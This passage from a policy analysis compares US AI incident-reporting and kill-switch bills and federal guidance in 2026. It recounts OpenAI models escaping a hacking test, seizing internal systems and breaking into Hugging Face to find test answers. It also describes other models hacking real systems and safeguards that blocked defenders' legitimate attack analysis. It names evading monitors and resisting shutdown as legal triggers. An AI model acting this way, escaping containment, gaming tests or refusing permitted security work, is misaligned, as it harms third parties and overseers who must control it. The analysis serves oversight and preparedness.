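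### Whether this amounts to licensing

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI's response to a government request supports this view. On June 26, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, it limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, because the government asked it to. A company that has just seen a competitor lose two products overnight will probably consult officials before a launch, and will find their opinion hard to ignore.

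The administration can correctly reply that no developer needs permission to release a model, and that Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. But companies might prefer a formal license in some respects, because licensing laws usually set criteria and provide some way to appeal. Under the present arrangement, a company has to guess what officials will object to.

Informal pressure is also hard for Congress and the courts to review. If a developer agrees to a change in a phone call, there may be no order for a judge to examine. The senators asked what legal authority officials had for telling a developer to change a model while an export control was still possible, and how they recorded such demands.

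### The October 2026 key practices

After several AI agents broke out of test environments, NIST, NSA and CISA wrote guidance on the problem, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may use it too.

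The guidance defines a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaks the rules or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in control. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. So if a criminal tricks a model into attacking a hospital, that is not primarily a control incident, however much damage it does.

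A control incident also differs from a loss of control, because the operator may correct the agent within seconds. It need not affect anyone outside the company. As Hoefer points out, the visa applications an Anthropic model filed on a real government website fit the definition fairly well.

This is a big change from May, when NIST's working definition for malfunctions covered only those that caused harm. But the NSA press release on the guidance describes the new definition more narrowly, referring to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might leave out an escape attempt that its engineers contained, which the guidance would count.

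A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, even if the company's own safeguards stopped it. Representative Moran's H.R. 9477 excludes such cases, so if companies follow the voluntary guidance, it would produce more information about safeguards that nearly failed than the bill would.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. **Prepare:** Developers restrict what agents can reach, build ways to stop them quickly, and rehearse their response.
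2. **Detect:** They watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitoring works.
3. **Respond:** They preserve evidence and shut down the unwanted activity.
4. **Recover:** They verify that the agents are contained before letting them resume work.
5. **Report:** They coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Developers can report incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. According to Hoefer, the guidance also asks them to reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and prepare an after-action report. Officials would learn much more from this than from the three facts the FRONTIER Act would require in every report.

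The guidance handles emergency planning better than most of the bills do. It recommends that companies run drills, which the FRONTIER Act does not require, and that they work with the people affected by an incident, who would not be informed under H.R. 9477. It also recommends that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. The Philadelphia police could have used such a channel to report the false tip they received from an Anthropic model.

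Its treatment of severity is weaker. Each company is supposed to create its own criteria and scores for incidents, so two developers might give the same event very different ratings. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until they agree on a common scale, it will be hard to compare companies' records or tell whether serious incidents are becoming more common.

### The White House task force

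President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is trying to build a broader reporting system. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force with three vice chairs. In October, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

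On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it until about February 12, 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report will cover threats to computer networks and essential services, biological dangers and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The agenda did not include new laws or rules.

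Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of the vice chairs, leads the design of the reporting system. It should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so it would cover the attacks that fall outside the definition of a control incident. By mid-November, Michael had described progress on national reporting standards (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The task force also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

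Putting a Pentagon official in charge has advantages because the department has secure communications and is a large customer that AI companies would not want to offend. But a developer might hesitate to describe a model's hacking abilities in detail to a department that could want to use them. H.R. 9477 would send reports to Commerce, and the October guidance gives companies three agencies to contact. Unless the task force settles on one place to report, a company in an emergency may have to call several agencies or guess which one to call.

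### The accord's deadlines

Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. After a meeting with the companies on December 3, the White House announced the following schedule, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
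| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their controls are supposed to monitor models to prevent them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This monitoring fairly directly addresses the year's most common kind of AI incident.

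The schedule is much faster than anything in the FRONTIER Act, which would give large developers a year just to publish their safety plans. It is also much easier to satisfy. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The January standards are internal, so companies may write rules they already meet.

The accord carries no legal penalty, so Trump's description of it as "morally binding" is fair. The companies may still keep it, because they made their promises publicly to an administration that had recently restricted one of them, and because hiring an auditor costs them very little. Keeping it will be harder if an auditor recommends delaying an important model.

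### Whether the agencies can do the work

A reporting system needs staff to read the reports and act on them. CISA and CAISI would receive many of the reports, help evaluate new models and update the playbooks. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 as the administration cut the federal workforce, and CAISI remains small and has no permanent director.

To improve its readiness, CISA gave its staff guidance in November 2026 on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The guidance should help officials decide faster in a crisis, but analysts would still have to work out, for example, what an AI agent did to a water company's network.

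A reporting law can also take years to take effect. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require operators to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours once CISA issues a final rule. More than four years later, the rule was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). In the meantime, CISA has expanded its existing incident reporting form to collect more detail on attackers' techniques.

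H.R. 9477 has no default threshold if Commerce's regulations are late, and the 2022 law suggests that this is a serious weakness. By contrast, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their October practices about three months after the OpenAI incident in July. Voluntary guidance is quicker because agencies do not have to go through the full rulemaking process or prepare to defend binding rules in court.

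### What a statute would add

Agencies have already created voluntary versions of most measures in the bills. The bills differ most from these versions in what companies must do and how officials may use their powers.

| Proposed in the bills | Already in place or under way | What a statute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Channels to three agencies, and a task force system still in development | A deadline, penalties and legal protection |
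| Emergency plans | CISA's playbook and the October practices | A duty to adopt and rehearse them |
| Testing before release | The framework under Executive Order 14409 | A duty to take part |
| Outside audits | The White House accord | Rules on auditors' independence and a date for results |
| Emergency orders | Export controls | Published criteria, and power over domestic and internal use |

A legal duty to report would probably make the most difference. Constantin notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The task force says it will not tolerate delays, but it cannot impose fines. The government could threaten a company's contracts or restrict its exports, but officials would hesitate to do either over a report that arrived ten days late. A modest daily fine would be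 a more believable threat.

The executive branch can also provide only some of the protection that companies need when they report. Federal agencies can promise not to punish a company for what it admits, but they cannot stop an injured customer from using the report in a lawsuit or a state attorney general from opening an investigation. Congress can prevent both, and H.R. 9477 would do so. The task force wants infrastructure operators to be able to speak up without legal risk, but that will be difficult to achieve without legislation.

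The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some information that companies share about cyber threats. It lapsed in January 2026 and Congress has evidently revived it since, but Constantin reported in November that it would expire again in December. Even if Congress renews it, the law was written with human hackers in mind, and a report that a model deceived its testers may not count as information about a cyber threat.

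A statute would usually last longer than an executive policy. A future president could cancel Executive Order 14409 as easily as President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, and the task force's work could end when its 120 days are up. But a statute with an expiry date can leave companies just as uncertain, as the 2015 law did. The seven-year term in S. 2938 is long enough for agencies to hire staff and build a useful record.

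The need for funding is a weaker argument for these bills. Only Congress can provide a lasting budget, but H.R. 9477, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would all create work without authorizing funds for it. If one of them passed unchanged, an understaffed agency would have more reports to read and a legal deadline for reading them. Congress could do more for readiness by funding CISA and CAISSI's current work than by passing an unfunded program. In testimony summarized in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Nick Leiserson urged two House subcommittees to "shore up our institutions" after several recent cyber incidents.

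A statute could also help Congress supervise agencies. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days, but as members of the minority party they could not compel a reply. H.R. 9477 would require Commerce to tell congressional leaders about the most urgent incidents within 48 hours. None of the reporting bills would require the department to explain an export control like the one it placed on Anthropic, so Congress could learn promptly about a dangerous model but not why officials had restricted it.

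## The bills compared on one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The incident is useful for comparing the bills because its dates are well documented and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

### Dates, damage and who told the government

Two models took part, according to OpenAI (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other was a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release, and it did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

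- **May 26:** By this date, models in OpenAI's research systems have reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue.
- **July 5:** After another alert, staff find that models have taken administrator control of an internal system. They take the system offline, and hacking tests resume on July 7.
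- **July 11–13:** The models break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models carried it out.
- **July 19–20:** A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its models to the attack. It informs Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI tells the public.
- **July 25:** OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. On July 29 it shuts down one more version.

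One of these dates is disputed. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which two people said OpenAI recognized its own model as soon as it read Hugging Face's July 16 post. OpenAI told Reuters the story had several inaccuracies but did not specify them. The four-day difference matters for any law whose deadline starts when the developer knows.

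The models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and got into accounts on four other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the immediate consequences limited but pointed out that they could have been much worse if the models had behaved the same way inside a hospital or power grid.

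The victim, Hugging Face, went to the authorities first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement agencies. Fox Business names the FBI and Booth mentions local police, so the company may have told both. By July 23 someone had briefed Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

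It is unclear what OpenAI told the government, or when. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company in August whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any other agency. OpenAI's reply named no agency, according to Casar (2026). Congress seems to have followed events mainly through the news. On July 31 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. Their letter, posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites company posts and press reports.

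### Voluntary reports and the NSA playbook

Suppose that each bill had become law early enough for agencies to finish their rules by May 2026.

A model that breaks out of a test violates its developer's policy, so the incident would count as a flaw under H.R. 9333 unless NIST's criteria, which do not exist yet, excluded it. But NIST would have learned of it only if someone chose to report it. OpenAI had little reason to report the events of May and June, which nobody outside the company knew about. Hugging Face could have filed a report by July 16 but could not have named the model.

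NIST could then have recorded the flaw and perhaps warned other developers, but it could not have made OpenAI stop anything. Those steps might have been worthwhile, because Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported.

An advantage of the voluntary database in S. 5061 is that NIST could have added the attack from Hugging Face's public post without waiting for a report. But the bill requires NIST to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, and Hugging Face did not know who the developer was until July 20.

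No one would have learned of the July attack from H.R. 3919's playbook on the theft of advanced AI. The intruders were a company's own models, and they took credentials, code and data. A developer that had followed the NSA's advice might have had tighter controls on its research systems, which would have helped, though largely by accident.

### Access to the models

Section 3 of S. 5061 would not have given the NSA access to the research prototype, the model it needed to see. The duty to provide access applies when a company introduces a model into commerce, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. OpenAI did begin a limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26. If that counted as introducing it into commerce, OpenAI would have had to give the NSA access to it by June 5.

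The agency might have learned how well GPT-5.6 could hack. It would then have sent OpenAI nonbinding guidance on threats to the model and on foreign actors' use of it. Neither topic covers a model that attacks another company to raise its own test score.

S. 2938 would have covered the research prototype, assuming OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations. A developer's duties under that bill begin before training, so the Energy Department could have asked for the model's weights and tested it in the spring. If the department had waited until July 21, it could still have demanded records of what went wrong.

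That would have been an improvement on what Congress could do. Casar asked OpenAI for the models' logs and did not get them. The Energy Department could have made the same request, backed by a fine of at least $1 million a day, if a court agreed that the program needed the logs. After reading the logs, the department could have recommended ways to contain the model, but it could not have required OpenAI to follow them.

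The incident also shows a risk in the Energy Department program that S. 2938 would create. OpenAI lost control of its models while measuring how dangerous they were, and the program would run the same kind of tests. A national laboratory may isolate models better than OpenAI did, but the bill sets no standard for isolation.

### Mandatory reports

H.R. 9477 would probably have covered the attack if Commerce's regulations had designated the two models. The bill requires developers to report a model that tries to obtain unauthorized access to systems, but it excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI could have pointed to that exclusion, since the test asked the models to hack.

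That argument is weak. The test was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, and OpenAI has said that what the models did was unintended. The exclusion also does not apply to a model in production deployment. Customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI could reply that the customer version had more safeguards.

The seven-day deadline would have mattered most for the earlier warnings. If the June 27 alert gave OpenAI reason to believe that its models were getting around safeguards, OpenAI would have had to report to Commerce by July 4, a week before the attack. A report on the takeover found on July 5 would have been due by July 12, when the models were already inside Hugging Face. A report on the May activity would have been due by about June 2, but Commerce's rules might not have covered a model still in training.

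How the bill applies to this incident depends largely on whose knowledge counts as the developer's. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how the models were communicating or why it mattered. The bill refers to what the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" but does not say whether an on-call engineer's knowledge is enough. Commerce would have to settle this in its rules, or companies would have a reason to keep bad news from their executives.

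If Commerce had received a report by July 4, it could have shared it with CISA and the FBI and asked OpenAI to pause the tests. When Hugging Face published its post on July 16, an official who remembered the report might have guessed where the attack came from, which could have saved up to four days. But Commerce could not have ordered a pause or used the report to punish OpenAI for the attack.

H.R. 9925 has a shorter deadline and a vaguer trigger. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define. The attack on Hugging Face surely qualifies. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, or on July 19 if OpenAI recognized its model on July 16. The takeover found on July 5 might also qualify, in which case a report would have been due to the under secretary by July 8. The June 27 alert is a more doubtful case, because staff then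 knew only that models were misusing an internal system.

This bill would at least have avoided the result in California, where the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, as Mission Local reported.

After a report, the under secretary could have required a special assessment by OpenAI's licensed auditor. The Attorney General could have gone to court if OpenAI had broken its own published safety plan. Whether letting the test continue on June 27 broke the plan would depend on what the plan promised. Commerce's minimum requirements for these plans, which nobody has written, would therefore matter a great deal.

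### Whether Commerce could have suspended the model

Of the six bills, only H.R. 9925 would have let an official order OpenAI to stop using the research model. The Commerce Secretary would first have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

The attack did far less harm than that, but section 8 is about risk, and a model that can break into a well-defended company without help might do far worse elsewhere. A Secretary who learned the facts on July 20 could plausibly have issued a provisional order. An order on July 8, when the only evidence was of trouble inside OpenAI, would have been much harder to justify. The power would therefore have been easiest to use after the attack was over, when OpenAI was already shutting down its tests.

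An order could still have helped. By default, it would have covered modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its output. This coverage matters in practice because OpenAI found and shut down another version four days after it had stopped work on the model. The Secretary would also have had to send the order to four congressional committees within three days.

### The six bills side by side

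| Bill | Voluntary or mandatory | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Limits on use of the information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9333 | Voluntary | An AI flaw, under criteria NIST has yet to write | None | NIST or an institution it chooses | None | None stated | None |
| H.R. 3919 | Mandatory for the NSA only | Threat of theft of advanced AI | 90 and 270 days after enactment, for reports to Congress | Intelligence committees | None | Some material may be classified | Advice |
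| S. 2938 | Mandatory | Developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | When the department asks | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | None stated | Test, demand materials, recommend |
| H.R. 9477 | Mandatory | Seven kinds of activity, for models Commerce designates | 7 days, or less if the danger is imminent or ongoing | Commerce, which tells congressional leaders of urgent cases within 48 hours | Up to $2 million a day | No use in lawsuits, regulation or enforcement against the developer, except over the reporting duty | Share information to reduce a danger; enforce the reporting duty |
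| S. 5061 | Access mandatory; incident reports voluntary | Release of a frontier model; a safety or security incident | 21 days before release; none for incidents | NSA; NIST | At least $100,000 a day for withholding access | Incident reports exempt from public-records laws; no limit on test results | Nonbinding guidance |
| H.R. 9925 | Mandatory | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | Commerce and participating state attorneys general; police in urgent cases | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Only staff who need a report may see it | Require an assessment; suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

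The two mandatory reporting bills would not have required OpenAI to inform officials of the attack itself any sooner than its blog post did, unless the company had known since July 16. OpenAI published the post one day after it says it made the connection, which is faster than companies usually act. In this case, the bills would have been useful for getting officials the warnings of June and early July, which OpenAI did not share until August.

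The bills also cover different stages of a model's life. S. 5061 ties its testing duty to release, while S. 2938, H.R. 9477 and H.R. 9925 can also cover a model that a company uses only in its own research. H.R. 9477 does so only if Commerce designates the model. H.R. 9925 counts a model as a frontier model once its training has passed the computing threshold, so the bill may miss problems early in a training run. Coverage of unreleased models matters more than it did in 2024 because companies now give their strongest ones long tasks with little supervision.

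The bills also show a trade-off between learning about an incident and acting on it. H.R. 9477 would probably have produced the earliest and fullest reports in July, but it most tightly limits what officials may do with them. H.R. 9925 gives officials more power, but OpenAI would only have to submit a three-line report, which state attorneys general could read.

### Measured against accounts of readiness

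Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the government, Congress and the AI companies were all "completely unprepared". OpenAI's timeline suggests the problem was a bit more specific, since its monitoring worked on June 27 and again on July 5, but the people who saw the alerts did not stop the tests for long.

Two earlier studies describe what better preparation would involve. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of emergency: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) considers how to detect a loss of control incident, escalate it to the right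 people and contain it.

The bills are strongest on detection. Together, S. 2938 and H.R. 9477 would give officials test results and early reports, which officials mostly lack now, but neither bill would require developers to monitor their models. H.R. 9925 comes closest to such a requirement, because it would make large developers describe how they identify incidents and then follow that description.

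The bills give much less attention to prevention. The obvious preventive measure in July was to better isolate tests in which a company deliberately turns off a model's safeguards. None of the six bills sets a minimum standard for such tests. Commerce could perhaps add one to its safety plan requirements under H.R. 9925, and S. 5061's AI Risk Board could recommend one.

Escalation requires agreement on what counts as an emergency, but S. 2938 defines loss of control very broadly and H.R. 9925 does not define it. Neither bill would give an engineer much help in judging the June 27 alert. The October 2026 federal guidance's definition of a "control incident" is more useful, and Congress could adopt it.

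The bills also focus on communication from the company to the government. In this incident, communication failed between on-call staff and the people who understood what the alerts meant. H.R. 9925 could help if a developer's plan named who must be told about an alert and who can halt a test, but the bill does not require that much detail.

OpenAI carried out the containment voluntarily, from July 20 to July 29. Under five of the six bills, officials would have had no way to speed it up. S. 2938 and H.R. 9925 could have given them some means of checking whether the company had found every copy, through a demand for records or a special assessment. An assessment takes weeks, though, and a missed copy could keep running on someone else's server in the meantime.

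### Gaps that none of the bills fill

None of the bills would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. OpenAI warned it anyway, on the day it says it made the connection, and said it would contact the other services whose accounts its models had used. A company with more to hide might have fixed its own systems and told no one. A requirement to tell victims promptly would be simple to write and seems hard to object to.

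None of the bills would have connected the attack report with OpenAI's records either. From July 16 to July 20, law enforcement knew about an attack by an unknown AI system, and OpenAI had records of models misbehaving in its own network. H.R. 9477 lets Commerce share reports with law enforcement, and H.R. 9925 lets members of the public report incidents, presumably including companies such as Hugging Face. But neither bill makes anyone responsible for matching a victim's report with a developer's, which would take a single office that both companies know how to call.

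The bills are also weak on investigation. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, to examine what its models had done. According to Casar, they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the events in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. H.R. 9925 would have given an auditor broader access, but OpenAI would have chosen the auditor, whose main task would have been to judge the company's safeguards. No bill provides for an independent public inquiry, and none expressly requires a developer to preserve its models' logs after an incident.

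Hugging Face also had a problem that none of the sponsors seem to have expected. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. The two leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee raised this problem in their letter. S. 5061 would let infrastructure operators try out new models before release, but it would not give the victim of an attack quick access to a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted security teams after the incident, but it would be sensible to arrange such access beforehand.

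None of the bills requires developers and officials to rehearse their response to an incident. In an exercise in the spring of 2026, they could have started with an alert like the one on June 27 and worked out who would decide whether to stop the test. CISA could organize such an exercise under its existing authority, as it did in 2024 for attacks on AI systems, but OpenAI would have to agree to take part.

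## Whether planning laws lead to shutdown powers or replace them

Five of the six bills would not have let any official order OpenAI to stop its runaway models in July 2026. Passing one of those five might give officials evidence and experience that would help them get a shutdown power later. Congress might also lose interest in the subject after passing it. Or the bill might make little difference, because Congress may grant emergency powers for reasons unrelated to earlier reports and plans.

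### Reports and plans as groundwork

Suppose the Homeland Security Secretary had a shutdown power and learned one Saturday night that an AI agent was attacking hospitals. The Secretary would need to know which model was responsible, which company ran it, and who there could act before Monday. It would also help to know what else would stop working if the company switched the model off. A registry, incident reports and a rehearsed plan could supply most of this information. Without them, the Secretary might not know where to send the order, and would not have known in the first days after the attack on Hugging Face.

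An official also needs evidence that can withstand a challenge from the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind an emergency order and prove at a hearing that adequate evidence supported it. A court could later set aside a final order as arbitrary. Months of test results and incident reports on a model would make such an order much easier to defend.

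Reports might also persuade Congress to grant shutdown powers. A member who doubts that models resist shutdown may change their mind after reading 40 reports of it from the companies themselves.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Good information would help officials use a shutdown power better, but Congress would not necessarily give them one, even after ten years of excellent reports. Without that power, officials would still have to ask companies to cooperate.

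### Reports and plans as a substitute

Congress passes very few AI laws, so a modest one may be all it passes for years. Supporters of the modest law can tell voters they have acted, and opponents of a stronger law can ask to see how the new system works first. That can take a long time. CISA, for example, still has not issued the final rule for the cyber reporting law that Congress passed in 2022.

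AI companies also have a reason to support the modest version. OpenAI proposed a framework in June 2026 that would require CAISI to test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release a model if the testers missed their deadline. If Congress enacted the plan, every developer could truthfully tell critics that the government already tested its models. OpenAI may also sincerely believe that officials would make bad decisions about releases.

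Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made a related complaint in a September letter to Senate leaders. They acknowledged that AI companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but argued that it would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

A modest law can also contain terms that hinder stronger regulation later. H.R. 9477 would limit the use of incident reports to regulate developers, so an agency that later gained the power to order repairs might have to gather its evidence again. Preemption is a bigger concern because it would remove state laws immediately, whether or not Congress ever passed something stronger. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its broad preemption would make it do more harm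 than good as written.

Congress can amend a law, but companies would fight to keep protections they already had, and an amendment needs as many votes as a new bill.

California's record gives this view some support. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state has since enacted incident reporting requirements and, in autumn 2026, two laws on outside auditing. One provides for independent verification organizations to assess new frontier models, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. IAPP noted that neither has a kill-switch requirement.

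California's example is weaker evidence than it looks that planning laws replace shutdown powers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before he signed the reporting law, so the reporting law cannot have caused the veto. California has also kept adding duties, which would be surprising if the first modest law had satisfied everyone.

### Why the two may be unrelated

Planning bills often come out of routine committee work. They cost little, rarely attract organized opposition and can pass a committee by voice vote. Emergency powers are controversial, and Congress may grant them only when a disaster makes inaction politically worse than a fight with industry. If so, a database enacted in 2027 would neither hasten nor delay a shutdown power in 2031.

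The order in which members proposed these ideas fits this view fairly well, because they did not need a record of incident reports to come up with stronger measures. Hawley and Blumenthal called for licensing advanced AI in 2023, two years before they introduced the testing program in S. 2938. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, with provisions on oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

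If planning laws lead to shutdown powers, we would expect bills that grant those powers to build on earlier reporting systems, and their sponsors to cite findings from those systems. If planning laws replace shutdown powers, we would expect sponsors to settle for planning. If the two are unrelated, we would expect shutdown powers to follow crises, regardless of when, or whether, Congress had passed a reporting law.

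### What would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026, four weeks after Moran's reporting bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover an AI system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and if the company offers it to others through an online service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that only publish model weights for download would probably be exempt, as would a startup with a powerful model and few customers. CISA would have 90 days to update these definitions by rule and would revise them every year, so it could close some of these gaps.

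The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
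- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The thresholds are uneven. Unintended harm meets the definition only if it is enormous, but a model that hides one trivial action from a monitoring tool would meet it without hurting anyone. An unintended goal would also count, even if it isn't dangerous.

The Secretary would also have to wait for an incident before acting. If tests showed that a model could disable a power grid but it had not yet caused an incident, the Secretary could do nothing under this bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before any incident, but only against an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

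The four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion protects companies that deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that no covered incident had occurred. Officials would have replied that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which would support the officials' argument, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

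The mismatch is probably due to timing. The text has a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the attack.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

CISA would have 90 days to require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down safely.

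When writing its rules, CISA would have to consider graduated responses to a credible risk of an incident. Before suspending a model, a company might slow it, limit its computing power or disable one capability. The company could also move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. If a model that dispatches ambulances began hiding its actions, switching the dispatchers to last year's version before turning off the new one would be far safer than just turning it off.

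An emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Homeland Security Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that those two officials could also order a shutdown, but under the bill's text only the Homeland Security Secretary could.

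After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check, visiting the site if necessary. These requirements are sensible because the July incident showed how hard it can be for a company to find every copy of a model, and because investigators cannot learn much from a deleted model.

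The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary issued it at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask and should have an answer by noon the following Monday. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving it.

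The largest omission is an end date. A Kill Switch order would continue until the Secretary or a court lifted it, whereas emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary took further steps. The Secretary would have to report each Kill Switch order to Congress, but with no deadline. These gaps and the low threshold for some incidents would give the Secretary broad discretion, limited mainly by the word "proportionate".

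A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, although a company that corrected a minor or technical violation within 30 days would owe nothing.

### What the bill takes from the planning bills

| Part of the Kill Switch Act | Closest planning bill | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 15 days | H.R. 9477 | H.R. 9477 allows 7 days at most, and covers near-misses and newly found capabilities |
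| Hiding from monitors and resisting shutdown | H.R. 9477 | Under H.R. 9477, a developer only has to report them |
| Loss-of-control scenarios | S. 2938 | The Energy Department would test for them and advise |
| Graduated responses and shutdown standards | S. 2938's contingency plans | Companies would have to be able to carry out a shutdown |
| Penalties of up to $2 million a day | H.R. 9477 | The Kill Switch Act adds a higher penalty for defying an order |
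| Exemption from public-records laws | H.R. 9477 | The Kill Switch Act does not bar officials or injured people from using reports against a company |

The overlap supports the groundwork view up to a point. Moran's two bills would also work better together. The Kill Switch Act would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident, by which time an order might be useless. H.R. 9477 would get a report to the government within a week, and that report might reveal a dangerous capability before the model had done anything wrong.

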